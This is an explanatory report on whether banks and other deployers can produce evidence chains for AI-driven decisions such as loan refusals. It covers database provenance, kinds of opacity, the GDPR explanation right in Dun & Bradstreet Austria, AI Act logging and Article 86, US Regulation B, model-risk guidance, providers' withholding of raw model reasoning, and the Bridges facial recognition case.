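# Whether AI decisions can be given the evidence chains that regulators ask for

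## What an evidence chain is, and the ways it can be missing

An evidence chain is a linked record that leads from a decision back to the inputs, sources, rules and computing steps that produced it. Banks, employers and public offices now leave many decisions about people partly or wholly to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Lawmakers and supervisors increasingly ask them to show how those systems arrived at a result, though the wording of the request differs between laws. Usually one organisation, the provider, builds or sells the AI system, and another, the deployer, uses it to make decisions. Either may fail to produce the chain because it is unwilling or because it is unable. It is hard to tell from outside which reason applies, because the person affected gets the same uninformative letter in both cases.

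### One refused loan, three systems

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a €12,000 loan because she scored 54 on its points scorecard and the pass mark is 60. The scorecard has ten lines, and each awards points for one entry on the application form, such as income, rent or savings. A missed card payment last spring lowered her score by 10 points. Her fourteen months in her current job earned 4 points fewer than two years would have, and she would have gained 5 points by asking for €8,000. The entries on the form are the inputs. The points are weights, fixed numbers that set how much each input counts. A clerk can redo the calculation in a minute.

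Now suppose the bank replaces the sheet with a neural network, which is a long series of weighted sums. A small one might have twenty inputs, two inner layers of fifty units each, and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies all twenty inputs by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The second layer does the same with the fifty results of the first, and the output unit combines the fifty results of the second. The weights and constants total 3,651 adjustable numbers. A training procedure, rather than a person, set each of them by making many small adjustments until the outputs fitted the bank's past loans, which are the training data. The intermediate results for one applicant are called activations, and they are lost after a fraction of a second unless the software saves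 them.

In the loan scenario of *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an expert study on explanations under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a neural network outputs a risk score, and the bank grants credit only if the score is below 0.5. An applicant who is denied with a score of 0.61 can't act on that number alone, so the bank adds a second program to produce a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the decision. *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (2021) describes a similar credit approval system designed by IBM, in which a neural network makes the decision, another algorithm works out a contrast with a different outcome, and the software inserts the result into a text template. The customer reads a fluent sentence that the network did not help produce, and the explanation is faithful only if it matches what the network actually did. *The explanation dialogues*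 assumes that the bank provides its explanations voluntarily and that they are faithful to the model.

In the last version, the bank uses an agent built around a language model, a very large neural network that generates text piece by piece, often with some randomness in how it chooses each one. The agent retrieves her credit report, her bank statements and the bank's lending policy, looks up news about her employer, and writes a two-page memo recommending refusal. The bank keeps a log, a time-stamped list of the documents retrieved and the model's inputs and outputs. It rents the model from a provider, so another company holds the weights and the training data.

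The memo is itself an output of the system, although its quotations and ordered reasons make it look like an evidence chain. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), a study of automated job interviews, shows the limits of checking quotations. Its procedure verifies whether the excerpts supporting an assessment appear in the candidate's answer. Only six of 648 assessments did not get a clean result, and the check reduced disagreements with the reference judgements from nine to eight. Most of the quotations were therefore authentic, but the check did not establish whether they were relevant or correctly interpreted. A loan memo can likewise quote a bank statement word for word and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

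### Five demands

People who ask how the bank reached its decision may want different things. A rule may require a record of the decision, a replay of it, the main reasons for it, the mechanism that produced it, or its origin in the model's training.

A record preserves the decision's inputs, the rule and system version that applied, who had the authority to decide, and the result. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) argues for keeping one because nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that the organisation never recorded. A good record makes a challenge possible but does not create a right to bring one. The paper also separates an explanation, which describes how a decision arose, from a justification, which gives reasons for accepting it. If an applicant's missed payment affects a bank's decision, the missed payment is part of the explanation, while the bank's policy on missed payments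 and the authority of whoever adopted it are part of the justification.

A replay means running the same system again on the same inputs and settings and getting the same output. It is a good test of whether the record is complete, but a bank could replay the refusal many times and still not know why it happened.

The main reasons are the few factors that most affected the result, including what change would have altered it. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, written for a Harvard working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, Doshi-Velez and Kortz (2017) concluded that this is the kind of explanation the law typically requires from human decision-makers. They wrote that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions. What were the main factors? Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? Why did two similar-looking cases get different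 decisions, or two different-looking cases get the same one? They note that a bank may properly treat income as decisive but should not rely on it to different degrees in apparently similar cases. They judged that AI systems could generally meet this standard, though doing so would sometimes be a considerable practical burden. The paper predates agents that write memos, and its argument applies better to the scorecard and the small network.

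The mechanism is the internal computation that turned the inputs into the output. Doshi-Velez and Kortz do not ask for it, because one can measure how strongly an input influences a result without tracing that computation. The training origin is the training data that led a model to behave as it did in a given case, which for the applicant means data about other people's loans.

| Demand | Points scorecard | Neural network | Language-model agent |
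|---|---|---|---|
| Record | The form, the sheet in force that day, the total of 54 | The twenty input numbers, the network's version, the score and the threshold | Each document as it stood that day, all text into and out of the model, the model's version and settings |
| Replay | Add up the ten lines again | Run the saved weights on the saved inputs | Rerun the same model on the same documents with the same random choices, if the provider still offers that model |
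| Main reasons | The missed payment, without which she would have reached the pass mark | The result of a post-hoc method | The memo's stated reasons, or reruns with one document changed |
| Mechanism | The addition | 3,651 weights and 101 activations | Billions of weights, applied again for each piece of text |
| Training origin | The past loans or the committee judgement behind the points | The past loans that shaped the weights | The provider's training text and any later training |

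### What database research means by provenance

Database researchers have an exact definition for tracing a result to its sources, which they call provenance. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates it with a travel website whose database holds two records for agencies and six for tours. A query asks which agencies offer boat tours. HarborCruz is in the answer because of two records, its own entry and its boat tour to Monterey. BayTours runs two boat tours, so three records contributed to its place in the answer, and these are its lineage. However, the agency's entry and either one of the tours would have been enough. A set of records that is enough to put a result in the answer is called a witness, and the why-provenance of BayTours consists of two witnesses.

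A list of the records that contributed to a result does not show how the result depends on them. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, give an example in which two results draw on the same two records, *r* and *s*, but depend on them differently. They write provenance as a polynomial, where multiplication stands for records used jointly and addition for alternative ways of obtaining the result. The first result has the provenance 2*r*² + *rs* and the second 2*s*² + *rs*. If record *r* turns out to be false, *r* is set to zero. The first expression then becomes zero and the second becomes 2*s*², so only the second result can still be derived.

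Provenance also depends on how the query is written. Cheney and colleagues give two queries that always return the same answers but have different witnesses, because one of them brings in an extra record that doesn't affect the result. Only the minimal witnesses, which contain no unnecessary records, are the same for both queries. A provenance record therefore describes one particular computation, and a different program that gives identical answers can have a different provenance.

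Provenance is useful in databases because most records are irrelevant to most answers. In the small neural network, however, every unit in the first layer takes in all twenty inputs, and every unit in the second takes in all fifty results of the first, so the lineage of the score of 0.61 contains every entry on the form and nearly every weight. (A unit whose result is zero for this applicant passes nothing on, so its weights are left out.) There are 50,000 separate routes by which the inputs and weights can combine, each leading from an input through two inner units to the output. Practically every past loan in the training data also had some effect on practically every weight. This provenance is complete, but it cannot explain why the bank approved a neighbour's loan and not this applicant's, because the list is almost the same for both.

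Someone still has to select from the list, which is a separate task. *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (2010) makes this point about ordinary databases, where finding the lineage is only the first step, and finding and ranking causes is harder to compute. A record counts as a cause if removing it would overturn the result, either by itself or once certain other records are gone. The fewer other records that have to be removed, the higher its responsibility. *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (2021) assigns a responsibility of 1 to a record whose removal overturns the result by itself, and ½ to a record that needs one other removed as well.

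The same reasoning applies to the scorecard. Without the missed payment, the applicant's total would be 64, a pass, so the missed payment has responsibility 1. A longer time in her job would raise her total only to 58, and a smaller loan only to 59, but both together would raise it to 63, a pass, so each has responsibility ½. Ranking the causes this way requires a definition of what matters, which the lineage alone does not supply.

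### From data to decisions

Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, extend the concept from data to whole decision processes. Decision provenance covers the inputs to a decision, the nature of the decision, and its flow-on effects, both while people design a system and while it runs. In the case of the refused loan, a credit bureau supplied some of the inputs, and the application may leave an entry in the applicant's file that the next lender's system uses as an input. According to Singh and colleagues, visibility over data usually ends at the boundary between pieces of software or between organisations. They also observe that the law often doesn't require a view of the internal workings, only information about who was involved, what in general is happening with the data, and what the risks are.

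Boundaries between organisations matter most for the agent. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, notes that dependence on another company's proprietary model can limit tracing to a single organisation, and that few or no standards exist for passing explanations between organisations. If the bureau's score, the provider's model and the bank's own policy all shaped the refusal, it is unclear whether the bank owes the applicant an account of each, of all three combined, or of the last step only. Within one organisation, the difficulty is more one of planning. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022) requires the audit trail to contain enough detail for every explanation the organisation has specified. Before the system starts making decisions, the bank must therefore decide what it will want to explain.

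### Five ways the chain can be missing

*Transparency as Answerability* (2026) treats a trace as the record of a whole run through a decision process, and separates whether the trace contains the information from whether the people concerned have access to it. A bank can fall short on either count, or even when it has a full trace and shares it freely. There are five failures to distinguish.

- Refusal: someone holds the information needed for an explanation and withholds it.
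- Loss: the surviving records fit several different histories, so no analysis can tell which one occurred.
- No short accurate account: any description brief enough for a person to take in is wrong about the system somewhere.
- Excessive computing cost: a definite answer exists, but finding it would take more computation than anyone can supply.
- No unique account: several explanations fit the decision equally well, and nothing in the system favours one of them.

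Even the scorecard shows the last failure in a mild form. "You missed a payment" and "you are new in your job and asked for too much" each identify factors that, if changed, would have reversed the refusal, so the bank needs a convention, such as preferring the shortest list, to choose between them. Whether a short, accurate explanation exists also depends on what it has to cover. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) offers a proof that no short explanation of a well-performing practical system can be completely faithful, which would require describing the system's whole behaviour and distinguishing that system from every other. The applicant asked about only one decision, so the explanation has much less to cover.

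An earlier classification, Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), distinguishes three forms of opacity in machine learning: deliberate secrecy by companies or states; technical illiteracy, since reading code is a specialist skill; and a mismatch between the mathematics of systems with very many variables and the way people reason. Deliberate secrecy corresponds to refusal. The mismatch combines three of the failures above, which are the lack of a short account, the amount of computing needed and the lack of a unique account. These are different problems, since a faster computer would reduce computing time but would not help anyone choose between two explanations that fit equally well. Burrell does not include loss, because she was concerned with systems that still exist and that an expert can examine. Technical illiteracy has no counterpart among the five failures, because it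 is a fact about the person asking, and the bank can remedy it by paying for an expert.

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009), a paper on simulations in science, defines a process as epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge. The process is essentially opaque if the agent's own nature makes it impossible to know them all. The first definition is very broad and covers the applicant with her form letter, the auditor who finds the log deleted and the engineer in front of 3,651 weights. Essential opacity is much narrower. It excludes refusal, which depends on somebody else's choice, and it does not capture what is distinctive about loss, which is that even an agent of unlimited intelligence could not reconstruct the deleted log.

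It doesn't fit the small network well either. One applicant's score takes 3,550 multiplications. A clerk doing one a minute would finish in about sixty hours, so human nature doesn't prevent a person from working through the whole calculation, as it plainly does with a language model. But the clerk would then have the number 0.61 and no better idea of why the bank refused the loan.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, raises the related objection that Humphreys does not settle which elements matter. If they are large, such as one complete run of the model, a person can know them easily. If they are as small as single additions, it is doubtful that each of them matters. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) proposed instead that a process is opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand, but Beisbart finds this too narrow. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that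 humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition covers the clerk, who checked everything without understanding it. It also puts every obstacle on a single scale of difficulty. A bank that deleted its log and a bank with two equally good explanations would both rank as opaque, though better record-keeping would have helped only the first.

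## What legal rules require to be shown

A bank that refuses a loan may have to account for its decision under data protection law, AI law and lending law, and its supervisor may also expect to see how it tested the model. The wording of each duty determines how much of an evidence chain the bank needs. Most of the duties require only a record or the main reasons. In a dispute about a phone contract, a court in Vienna came closest to ordering more than that.

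### A €10 phone contract in Vienna

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. This right applies at least where a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The controller, the organisation responsible for the processing, must supply the information. Lawyers long disagreed over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, and the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

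The case began when a mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman whom the judgment calls CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to disclose meaningful information about the logic of the assessment.

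D&B challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that a trade secret meant it did not have to disclose more. It had already given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had equal weight in it. In October 2019 the court found that this did not let her understand how the score came about. It held that D&B had broken the GDPR by failing to provide meaningful information or, at the very least, by failing to explain adequately why it could not.

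That decision became final, but D&B sent CK nothing further. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce it, nevertheless considered that the company had done enough. CK then went to the Administrative Court of Vienna, which appointed an expert to establish what information D&B had to give her. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor (date of birth, address, sex and so on), the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also said D&B should supply the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers, so that she could check the other information. With all this, CK could have recalculated her own score and tested the formula on other people's scores.

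The Viennese judges wanted a way to check D&B's disclosure because the information it had given CK, including the score, showed very good credit standing, while the profiling behind the refusal had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The judges reasoned that if people could not verify what a controller told them, any controller could supply incorrect information and the right would be useless. They referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

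The Court of Justice took the main question to be whether CK could demand an "exhaustive explanation" of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It answered that a person may require the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to reach a specific result, but it left out the word "exhaustive". The explanation must be relevant, concise, and easy for the person to obtain and understand.

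The judges derived this from the wording, context and purpose of the GDPR. The language versions differ on "meaningful": the Dutch word is closer to usefulness, the Romanian to relevance and the Spanish to importance. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. "Procedure" and "principles" come from the Czech and Polish versions, which use those words where the English text has "logic". The requirement to be concise comes from Article 12, which governs all information that a controller gives to people about their data. The argument from purpose rests on Article 22, which lets people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. They cannot do this effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

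The judges also recognised a right to an explanation of "the functioning of the mechanism involved", but they did not mean the whole internal computation. They held that a controller does not meet its duty merely by communicating a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A bank that sent a loan applicant only the 3,651 numbers of its small neural network would therefore still be in breach. Nor could the bank argue that the network was too complicated to explain, because the judges held that complexity does not relieve a controller of the duty.

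They also suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Viennese court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell her how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. With the loan scorecard, the bank would tell the applicant that without the missed payment she would have scored 64 and passed. This is a demand for the main reasons, and is close to one of the three questions in Doshi-Velez and Kortz. The national court still has to decide whether such an explanation is enough in a given case.

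The Court of Justice treated the mismatch between the two assessments as two issues. If D&B had never given CK the profile it prepared for the phone company, she could obtain it through her general right of access to her data. But the reason the two results differed was part of the "logic involved", so D&B had to explain the procedure and principles that produced the actual result.

The words "actually applied" therefore require a faithful explanation. A clear account of some other calculation is not enough, and CK appears to have received something of that kind. The Viennese court had also asked the judges whether the information must be full enough for the person herself to determine whether it is accurate. They did not adopt that test, so CK has no general right to the material she would need to check the explanation.

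A supervisory authority or court can do some of that checking. If a controller believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the allegedly protected material to the authority or court, which balances the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access where it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR precludes such a provision, because the interests must be balanced case by case and a member state cannot decide the result in advance.

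D&B had to explain the score, even though the phone company turned CK away, because the same court had held in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. If a credit bureau's score determined the loan refusal, the applicant can therefore demand an explanation from the bureau. This partly answers who must give her an explanation when several organisations contributed to the decision.

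### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The GDPR right becomes uncertain once an employee makes the final decision. If a loan officer seriously weighs the agent's memo against the file before signing a refusal, the decision no longer rests solely on automated processing, so the applicant may have no guaranteed right to learn the logic behind the memo. The EU's AI Act of 2024 can still apply, because its duties depend on what the system is for. The strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, access to public benefits and assessing people's creditworthiness, and systems that form part of products that already need safety approval under the laws listed in Annex I.

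The loan scorecard probably falls outside the Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The scorecard makes no inferences, because a committee set its points and a clerk adds them up. The neural network and the agent fit the definition. The same text defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds its own agent on a rented language model can therefore be both the provider and the deployer of the lending system, while the company that made the model has separate duties.

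Article 12 requires that high-risk systems be technically able to log events automatically over their lifetime. To give a level of traceability appropriate to the system's use, the logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its sale, and monitoring its operation by the deployer. The article does not say that the logs must allow an outsider to reconstruct each decision. It sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. For credit systems, the provider has to work out what "appropriate" traceability involves.

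Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26) must keep the automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep them as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. A bank that rents a language model controls the prompts it sends and the text it receives, but not what the model's maker records on its own servers.

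Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions with them. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output, so a provider whose system has no such capability has nothing to describe. The article comes closest to requiring the main reasons, but the information goes to the bank rather than the applicant.

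Article 86 entitles the applicant to obtain from the deployer clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right, so for fully automated refusals the GDPR comes first.

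These words require the main reasons for the *decision*, which the bank made. A bank could say that its officer considered an AI-generated risk score of 0.61 alongside the payment history and judged the risk too high. That describes the system's role and gives the main elements of the decision. It is less clear whether the bank must also explain why the score was 0.61, and a narrow reading would leave the applicant with less than CK won. A court that wanted to avoid this could rely on the word "meaningful", which appears in both laws.

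### Whether the 2026 amendments postponed Article 86

Most high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, citing delays in preparing technical standards and establishing national authorities. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The postponed sections contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk and all the articles on logs and transparency described above (12, 13, 19 and 26). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered through product safety law.

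The amendment does not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, and it changes nothing between Article 77 and Article 95, so Article 86 is unaltered. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable. The right to an explanation therefore appears to have applied since that day, sixteen months before the start of the logging duties that would help a bank honour it.

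It is doubtful that anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 covers a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and a system becomes high-risk through Article 6, which has been postponed. Article 6 also exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, so the annex alone does not determine which systems are high-risk. An applicant could reply that the annex clearly lists credit scoring. She could add that the 2024 timetable postponed one group of systems together with "the corresponding obligations in this Regulation", whereas the new version names only the three sections, and that legislators could have reused that phrase if they had wanted to postpone Article 86 as well.

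A second obstacle is harder to avoid. Under Article 111, as amended by the European Parliament and Council, if a high-risk system was already on the market or in service before the postponed duties begin, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from then on. The prohibitions in Article 5 apply regardless. Operators include deployers, so read literally, Article 111 shields a bank from an Article 86 request about any scoring system it put into service before December 2027 and has not significantly redesigned since. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030 in any case, but private lenders have none. Although the legislators did not postpone Article 86, most loan applicants will have to wait to benefit from it, and some may never do so.

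### Specific reasons in American lending law

The United States has required reasons for credit refusals for decades, and its rules are more detailed about what counts as a reason. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a statement of reasons to contain the specific reasons for the adverse action. Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must either state the reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The statement must indicate the principal reasons. Saying that she failed to achieve a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not enough, so a letter that said only "54 points, pass mark 60" would break the rule.

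Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not omit a factor that was a principal reason. According to the interpretation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of employment" without adding that the time was too short. An American lender can therefore comply without telling the applicant what change would have altered the result, which is the information that the European judges suggested providing.

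The interpretation also allows more than one way to choose the principal reasons from a scorecard. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, or use another method that gives substantially similar results. The two comparisons can produce different reasons, and a letter based on either would comply. The loan applicant lost 10 points for her payment record, 4 for her time in the job and 5 for the amount she requested. Suppose the average losses on the same factors were 3, 1 and 4 points for people who only just passed, and 4, 3 and 1 for all applicants. Compared with those who just passed, she fell short by 7, 3 and 1 points, so a letter with two reasons would name her payment record and her length of employment. Compared with all applicants, she fell short by 6, 1 and 4, so the letter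 would name her payment record and the amount she requested.

Regulation B also requires lenders to keep records for 25 months after they notify a consumer of a decision. The records must include her application, the information used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons. The retention period is about four times the minimum under the AI Act, and the duty applies to each application rather than to events in a system.

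The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, explained how these duties apply to AI in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it held that lenders who base credit decisions on complex algorithms must still give specific reasons, and may not use a model too opaque for them to do so. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on the official sample form when that reason did not accurately describe why they had refused credit.

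The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The notice of withdrawal, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but adds that the agency should not enforce or otherwise rely on the documents in the meantime.

The withdrawal did not change the statute or the regulation, and most of what the circulars required was already in them. A lender that gives a convenient but inaccurate reason still violates the requirement to describe the factors it actually considered. But the withdrawal removed an explicit federal statement that an opaque model is no defence. A borrower's lawyer now has to argue the point from the older texts, which were not written with neural networks in mind.

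### What financial supervisors expect

Supervisors want to know whether a bank understands and controls the models it relies on, and are less interested in any one applicant. In the United States, the standard text used to be SR 11-7, a letter that the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. It called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates, its limits and its assumptions.

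The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The two other federal bank regulators issued the same text, and one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance is less demanding about documentation. It says little more than that adequate documentation helps a bank manage its models, keep operating without interruption and correct faults. On conceptual soundness, it says that examining a model's theoretical construction may be impractical for some models, and that interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may work better. It also acknowledges that a bank may never receive the code, data or method behind a model it buys from a vendor, but says the bank should still understand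 the model's design and performance.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices caused by poor control of models. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes simple arithmetic, fixed rules that rest on no statistical or economic theory, and generative and agentic AI, which the regulators describe as novel and rapidly evolving. Of the three loan systems, it clearly covers only the small neural network. It would also cover a scorecard if the points had been set statistically. It does not cover the agent, which is the hardest of the three to explain, although the Federal Reserve still expects a bank's general risk management to determine the controls for such systems. The OCC has said that the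 regulators plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

Canada has taken a broader approach. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises federally regulated banks and insurers, published its final Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline defines a model as an application of theoretical, empirical or judgemental assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI methods, that processes input data to generate results. This definition covers all three loan systems, even a scorecard built on a committee's judgement. Institutions should keep an inventory of their models and manage each one from design to retirement, with more scrutiny for riskier models.

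The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets, has no power to bind firms, so a broker's or fund manager's duty to explain a decision has to come from national rules. IOSCO's 2026 toolkit on AI is for supervisors. Its 2021 guidance asked regulators to consider requiring firms to give clients meaningful information about AI that affects them.

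All these supervisory texts call for a record of the model (its purpose, design, tests and known limits) rather than of individual decisions. A bank could satisfy its supervisor with its model documentation and still be unable to say which version of the model refused a particular applicant, or what data it was given.

### Whether any rule requires the whole chain

None of these rules requires the full mechanism to be shown. The AI Act comes nearest by letting market surveillance authorities obtain the source code of a high-risk system if they need it to assess compliance and if testing and documentation have proved insufficient. This power does not oblige anyone to explain how the code and the weights produced a particular refusal. In data protection law, the Court of Justice of the European Union required a concise explanation rather than an exhaustive one.

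None of these rules requires a replay either. The Viennese expert's list would have allowed CK to recalculate her score, but the Court of Justice did not make such a list part of the general right. The rules cover training origin only in general terms. The AI Act requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to describe the training data and where they came from, and it requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Both duties concern the data as a whole, and no provision entitles the loan applicant to learn which past loans led the network to refuse her.

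An evidence chain also needs links between its parts. Under the AI Act, the provider holds the technical documentation and the deployer holds the logs, while the applicant receives a few reasons under the GDPR or Regulation B. These provisions do not require the bank to connect a reason in its letter to an entry in its log, or that entry to a documented version of the model. A bank could therefore meet each duty without anyone comparing the three accounts of the same refusal.

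| Rule | What it requires | Demand | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The controller explains to the person the procedure and principles actually applied | Main reasons, faithfully stated | In force |
| AI Act, Article 12 | The provider builds in automatic logging of relevant events | Record | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer keep the logs they control for at least six months | Record | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |
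| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider enables the deployer to interpret the output | Main reasons, where the system can supply them | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer explains to the person the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Main reasons | Not postponed, but of doubtful effect before December 2027 |
| Regulation B | The lender gives the applicant specific principal reasons and keeps the file for 25 months | Main reasons and record | In force; CFPB withdrew the 2022 and 2023 circulars |
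| US model-risk guidance (SR 26-2) | The bank documents, tests and monitors its models | Record of the model only | Replaced SR 11-7; not enforceable; excludes generative and agentic AI |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | The institution inventories its models, AI included, and manages them throughout their life | Record of the model only | Takes effect on 1 May 2027 |

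## Refusal: when the explanation exists but is withheld

A failure to explain a decision is a refusal if a court order, a contract term or a payment would produce the explanation. Dun & Bradstreet Austria's reliance on a trade secret in the dispute over the phone contract was a refusal because the company had the formula and a court could order it to hand it over. If a bank has deleted its log, the failure is a loss, because a judge can fine the bank but cannot recover the log.

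Whether an order produces the explanation depends on who receives it and when. An order against a bank produces nothing if only the provider of its model has the information, though the same order against the provider might. If the bank resists a request until its retention period runs out and then deletes the log, the information is lost and the case is no longer one of refusal.

### Summaries in place of a model's reasoning

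Many recent language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, calls this text reasoning tokens and gives GPT-5.5 as an example. If the loan agent runs on such a model, the reasoning that preceded its memo exists as text, at least for a time. OpenAI offers customers a summary of the reasoning but does not show them the raw text. It can also return the reasoning in encrypted form, so that the customer's software can send it back with the next request. The bank may then store the full text on its own servers without being able to read it. Vercel, which gives developers access to many providers' models, also describes summaries as an option in its documentation, next to a sample request to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

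Withholding the raw reasoning is a business decision rather than a technical limit. OpenAI has released the weights of another model, gpt-oss, for anyone to run. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can pass on that model's raw reasoning, and adds that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this for the time being. A contract term could change that, so it counts as a refusal under the test. This does not settle whether the raw text would be a faithful explanation.

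Even the summary may be missing. According to a reply in the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, o3 and o3-pro sometimes left it out, particularly when a request gave the model tools, as the loan agent's would. Customers also had to verify their organisation to receive summaries. In another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent confirmed a fault that left short summaries empty on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A customer cannot tell from an empty field whether a policy or a bug caused it.

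### How a provider's refusal becomes a deployer's inability

Once the bank has signed the contract, it cannot give the applicant a text that the provider refuses to let it read. Before signing, the bank could have insisted on access or chosen a model with public weights, though a small bank may have little power to insist.

In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a 2026 analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot argue that EU law is getting better at settling which organisation bears the legal duty, but that this organisation often lacks the technical evidence it needs. Business software that calls an AI service often logs the inputs and outputs, but often not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, configuration, thresholds, or later processing of the result.

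The provider is responsible for only part of that list. The bank writes the prompts, retrieves the documents and sets the threshold, so it is responsible if no record of them exists. The model version is harder to establish, because providers update and replace hosted models, and a system that the bank tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. If the provider kept a version history, an order or a contract term could still compel its disclosure. If nobody kept one, it may be impossible to tell which configuration was used to refuse the loan.

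### A police force that could not check its software

South Wales Police used live facial recognition software in public places to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Edward Bridges challenged this, and the Court of Appeal decided the case, *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), partly on the public sector equality duty. This duty, set out in the Equality Act 2010, requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. Bridges complained that the police had never found out whether the software was biased against women or ethnic minorities, though he did not claim that it was.

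The software came from a group of companies owned by NEC. Paul Roberts, who worked for one of them, told the court that the precise makeup, scale and sources of the training data were commercially sensitive. He would say only that the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that without the datasets neither he nor the police could tell whether the system discriminated.

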